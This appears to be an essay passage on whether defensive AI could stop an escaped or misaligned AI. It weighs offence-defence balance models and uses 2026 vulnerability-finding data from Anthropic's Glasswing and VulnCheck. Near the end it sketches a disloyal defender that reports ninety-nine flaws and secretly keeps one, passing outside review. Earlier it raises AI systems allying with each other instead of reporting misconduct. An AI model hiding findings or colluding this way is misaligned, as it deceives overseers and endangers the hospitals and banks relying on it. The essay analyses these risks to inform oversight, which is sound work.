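Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, worried that a very capable AI might defeat people's attempts to give it the right aims. LeCun replied that people could build similarly powerful AI to set those aims. He compared this to training an image generator against a second network that learns to spot its fakes. Bengio pointed out that the second network has biases, and that if it is fixed, the generator learns the wrong thing. He also took Russell's objection to defensive robots to be that they would carry weapons and could have the wrong aims too, which is the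 inheritance argument applied to LeCun's defender.

In 2023 the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed in Wired that AI systems should hold each other accountable, much as rival firms and lawyers do. Each AI would have a registered identity tied to specific hardware, and others could refuse to deal with any AI that lacked one. AI systems that reported misconduct would earn rewards. No single defender would have to be trustworthy. But the plan works only if AI systems prefer the rewards to allying with each other, and an escaped system might act through a person or a stolen identity instead of registering.

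Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples included protection against disease, more secure software and tools for checking information. This approach is a better reply to the inheritance argument than hoping that good AI will win. AI may help design an air filter or write a secure program, but the product, once people have checked it, has no aims that anybody needs to control.

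Buterin was less confident about relying on a balance among many AI systems. He came to suspect that such a balance is unstable after seeing Ethereum's community work deliberately to stop any one piece of software or group from dominating its network.

### Why attack may be easier

A popular argument for giving everyone access to powerful AI is that good AIs would defeat bad ones because there are more good people. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee a well-behaved AI. A hospital's defensive AI, for example, might itself become dangerous.

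He also argues that a majority of good AIs could still lose, because the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence. Attackers can choose to strike where defence is slow. His main example is an engineered disease, which an attacker could prepare in secret and release all at once, so that defenders would only start looking for a treatment while it spread. Human attackers have a reason to hold back because the disease could reach them too, but an AI trying to eliminate humanity would not have that reason.

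Having many defenders helps when their strength adds up, but an attacker may need only one gap. If defenders stop 99% of attacks and each attack is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63%. A shop can recover from a break-in and improve its locks, so stopping 99% of attacks might be excellent protection for it. The same rate might be useless against attacks that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the first success.

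The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled a related problem, in which the first very capable AI tries to disable a second one before it can protect itself. Attack time is how long the first AI needs to prepare its attack, defence time is how long the second needs to prepare its defence, and the lag is how much later the second one starts. The attacker wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

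Suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes five. A defender that starts four days late finishes on day nine and survives, but one that starts six days late finishes on day eleven and loses, even though defending takes half as long as attacking. In one illustration, the defender probably starts months late, while attack and defence each take days. The attacker then has at least a 92% chance of winning, because it can usually strike before the defender has begun.

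The model assumes that there is only one attack and that a finished defence always works. It therefore leaves out much of the difficulty for real defenders, who have to keep defending with protection that may be imperfect. It also leaves out the possibility that the defender sees the danger first, which often happens in computer security.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think that several powerful AIs would be safer for people than one. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner probably won't be, but about a tenth of a large population will. People might also influence events by joining a coalition, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long war between AIs. The chances of alignment also may not be independent. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, even a large population might contain no aligned AI.

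### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security is the best available test of these arguments, because both sides already use AI and organisations publish counts of what happens. Google has identified an attacker with a tool for exploiting a zero-day, which is a security flaw that attackers use before the software's makers know about it. Google believes AI helped to develop the tool. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

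For defence, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source projects a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each program and are often volunteers. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November:

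| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have fixed | 629 |

The company says human review is "the rate limiting step". It has confirmed many flaws it has not yet had time to report.

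The security company VulnCheck counts fewer repairs. Its review of the public ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while 217 counts only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger count is fairer to Anthropic, but even by that count maintainers have fixed only about one reported flaw in eight.

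The gap has been growing. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of possible flaws in the ledger rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in criticising a rival source, but these totals come from Anthropic.

Some of the extra work is wasted. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring files, found that 19 of 34 Anthropic reports about it described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The other nine were still waiting for a verdict. Careful checking before reporting seems to help. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller AI search, says it verifies every flaw before a maintainer sees it, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of 120 flaws in 15 projects. The sample is small, and KIberblick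 is describing its own product.

Companies that repair their own software keep up better with the flaws AI finds. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found two versions before. Maintainers of open-source projects had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Mozilla has staff for this work and can release a new version itself, while a volunteer maintainer may have only a few hours a week.

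More staff would not remove every delay, because a hasty repair can do damage too. In November 2026, a fault that Microsoft had introduced in a July update disrupted Microsoft 365 for about 80% of customers, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Testing missed the fault because it appeared only under heavy use. The article advises companies to test every update on less important machines first, which gives attackers more time.

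### How often attackers use the flaws

An unrepaired flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it. Security organisations recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, a share that has stayed steady. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers put the share at 0.23%. The two organisations keep separate lists, and neither can count attacks that nobody has noticed.

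The number of exploited vulnerabilities is rising even though their share of the total is steady, because the total is growing. Google recorded 141 from January to August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. The number it considers high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in those eight months.

Attackers have also fallen behind the growth in discoveries. According to Help Net Security's December forecast, 2026 has so far had 114% more reported vulnerabilities than all of 2025, 70% more exploits and 22% more updates in one company's catalogue. The last figure probably understates the repairs, because one update can fix many flaws. Microsoft's November updates fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities, only one of which attackers were already using.

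Timing is better evidence of who is ahead. If attackers' AI were finding new flaws first, the share of exploited flaws used before publication should be rising. In VulnCheck's data, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the share that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Google's counts also suggest a falling share, although the number of zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11.

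Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind both this study and the criticism of Glasswing, concludes that for now the strongest AI models are more likely to help defenders than attackers. But in March 2026 Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, warned that defenders were losing the battle over vulnerabilities.

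Both can be right, because defenders lose their advantage when a flaw becomes public. A defender who finds a flaw first can tell the maintainers privately and publish the details later. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the lag is then negative, since the defender starts before the attacker. Once the details are public, attackers know where to look, and anyone who has not installed the repair needs to do so before an attacker exploits the flaw. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study published repairs and find ways to exploit machines that lack them.

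Some of these races are very short. An AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers exploited it within four days of its publication. VulnCheck recorded the first attempted attack on a supermarket refrigeration controller an hour and forty minutes after the device's flaws appeared in a public database. The manufacturer has released no fixes for the device since March, so its owners can only disconnect it from the internet or replace it. After saboteurs disabled refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets, French investigators found equipment from the same product family among the compromised machines. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the sabotage.

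The supermarket example supports Bengio's point that attackers choose where to strike. An AI that makes Firefox safer does not protect a refrigerator controller that its manufacturer has abandoned. Going by the 2026 figures, AI has helped defenders most where one organisation can find, repair and update its own software, and least where different people, or nobody, are responsible for those jobs.

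This mixed result comes from one field and is little guide to engineered diseases. Software makers can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, and a company can restore its files from a backup. A new vaccine takes much longer to test and deliver, and deaths in the meantime cannot be reversed. Buterin's proposal is most valuable in such fields, where improving defence in advance may be the only way to keep the lag from deciding the outcome.

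### Control of the defending AI

The security figures come from AI systems that work, or at least appear to work, for their owners. They show how well such systems find flaws, but not whether people could control a defender strong enough to defeat an escaped superintelligence.

Even an AI defender that obeys its owner can be dangerous if other people use it. When Anthropic began testing Mythos, it said that no company had safeguards good enough for a broad release of such models. It therefore limits who may use Mythos, which also excludes many people who could use it to protect themselves. IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) quotes the security expert Ed Skoudis, who hopes that defenders can remove flaws before attackers have a comparable model. It also quotes Nick Reese of New York University, who warns that Glasswing's store of unrepaired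 flaws is "a big target", and mentions a report that Mythos had broken its own design rules.

Defensive AI also needs software to run it, and that software has flaws. Google's researchers counted over 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related programs in 2026, half of them in tools that coordinate AI agents. The researchers have confirmed attacks on only a handful, but every hospital that installs a defending agent must also defend that agent and the software it runs on.

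A disloyal defender could be hard to notice. Suppose a model finds a hundred flaws in a bank's software, reports ninety-nine and keeps one for later use. The outside firms that check its reports would confirm ninety-nine real flaws and rate the model highly, because they examine only what it reports. Scanning the same software with a different company's model would help if that model found the unreported flaw. There is some reason to hope it would, since the ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck expects that the longer a flaw remains, the more likely someone else is to find it.

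People have kept this kind of AI under reasonable control mostly because it writes reports. Experts can test each reported flaw, and maintainers decide whether to change their programs. This review also slows repairs, and Anthropic has already sent maintainers 3,225 findings without the usual outside check, often because the maintainers asked for them. The next step is to let AI write and install the repairs as well. This would make the defender much faster, but it could then change the software of every hospital and bank that relied on it, and people would have less chance to catch a bad change. They would be under the most pressure to allow this against an escaped AI, when misjudging the defender would be most dangerous.
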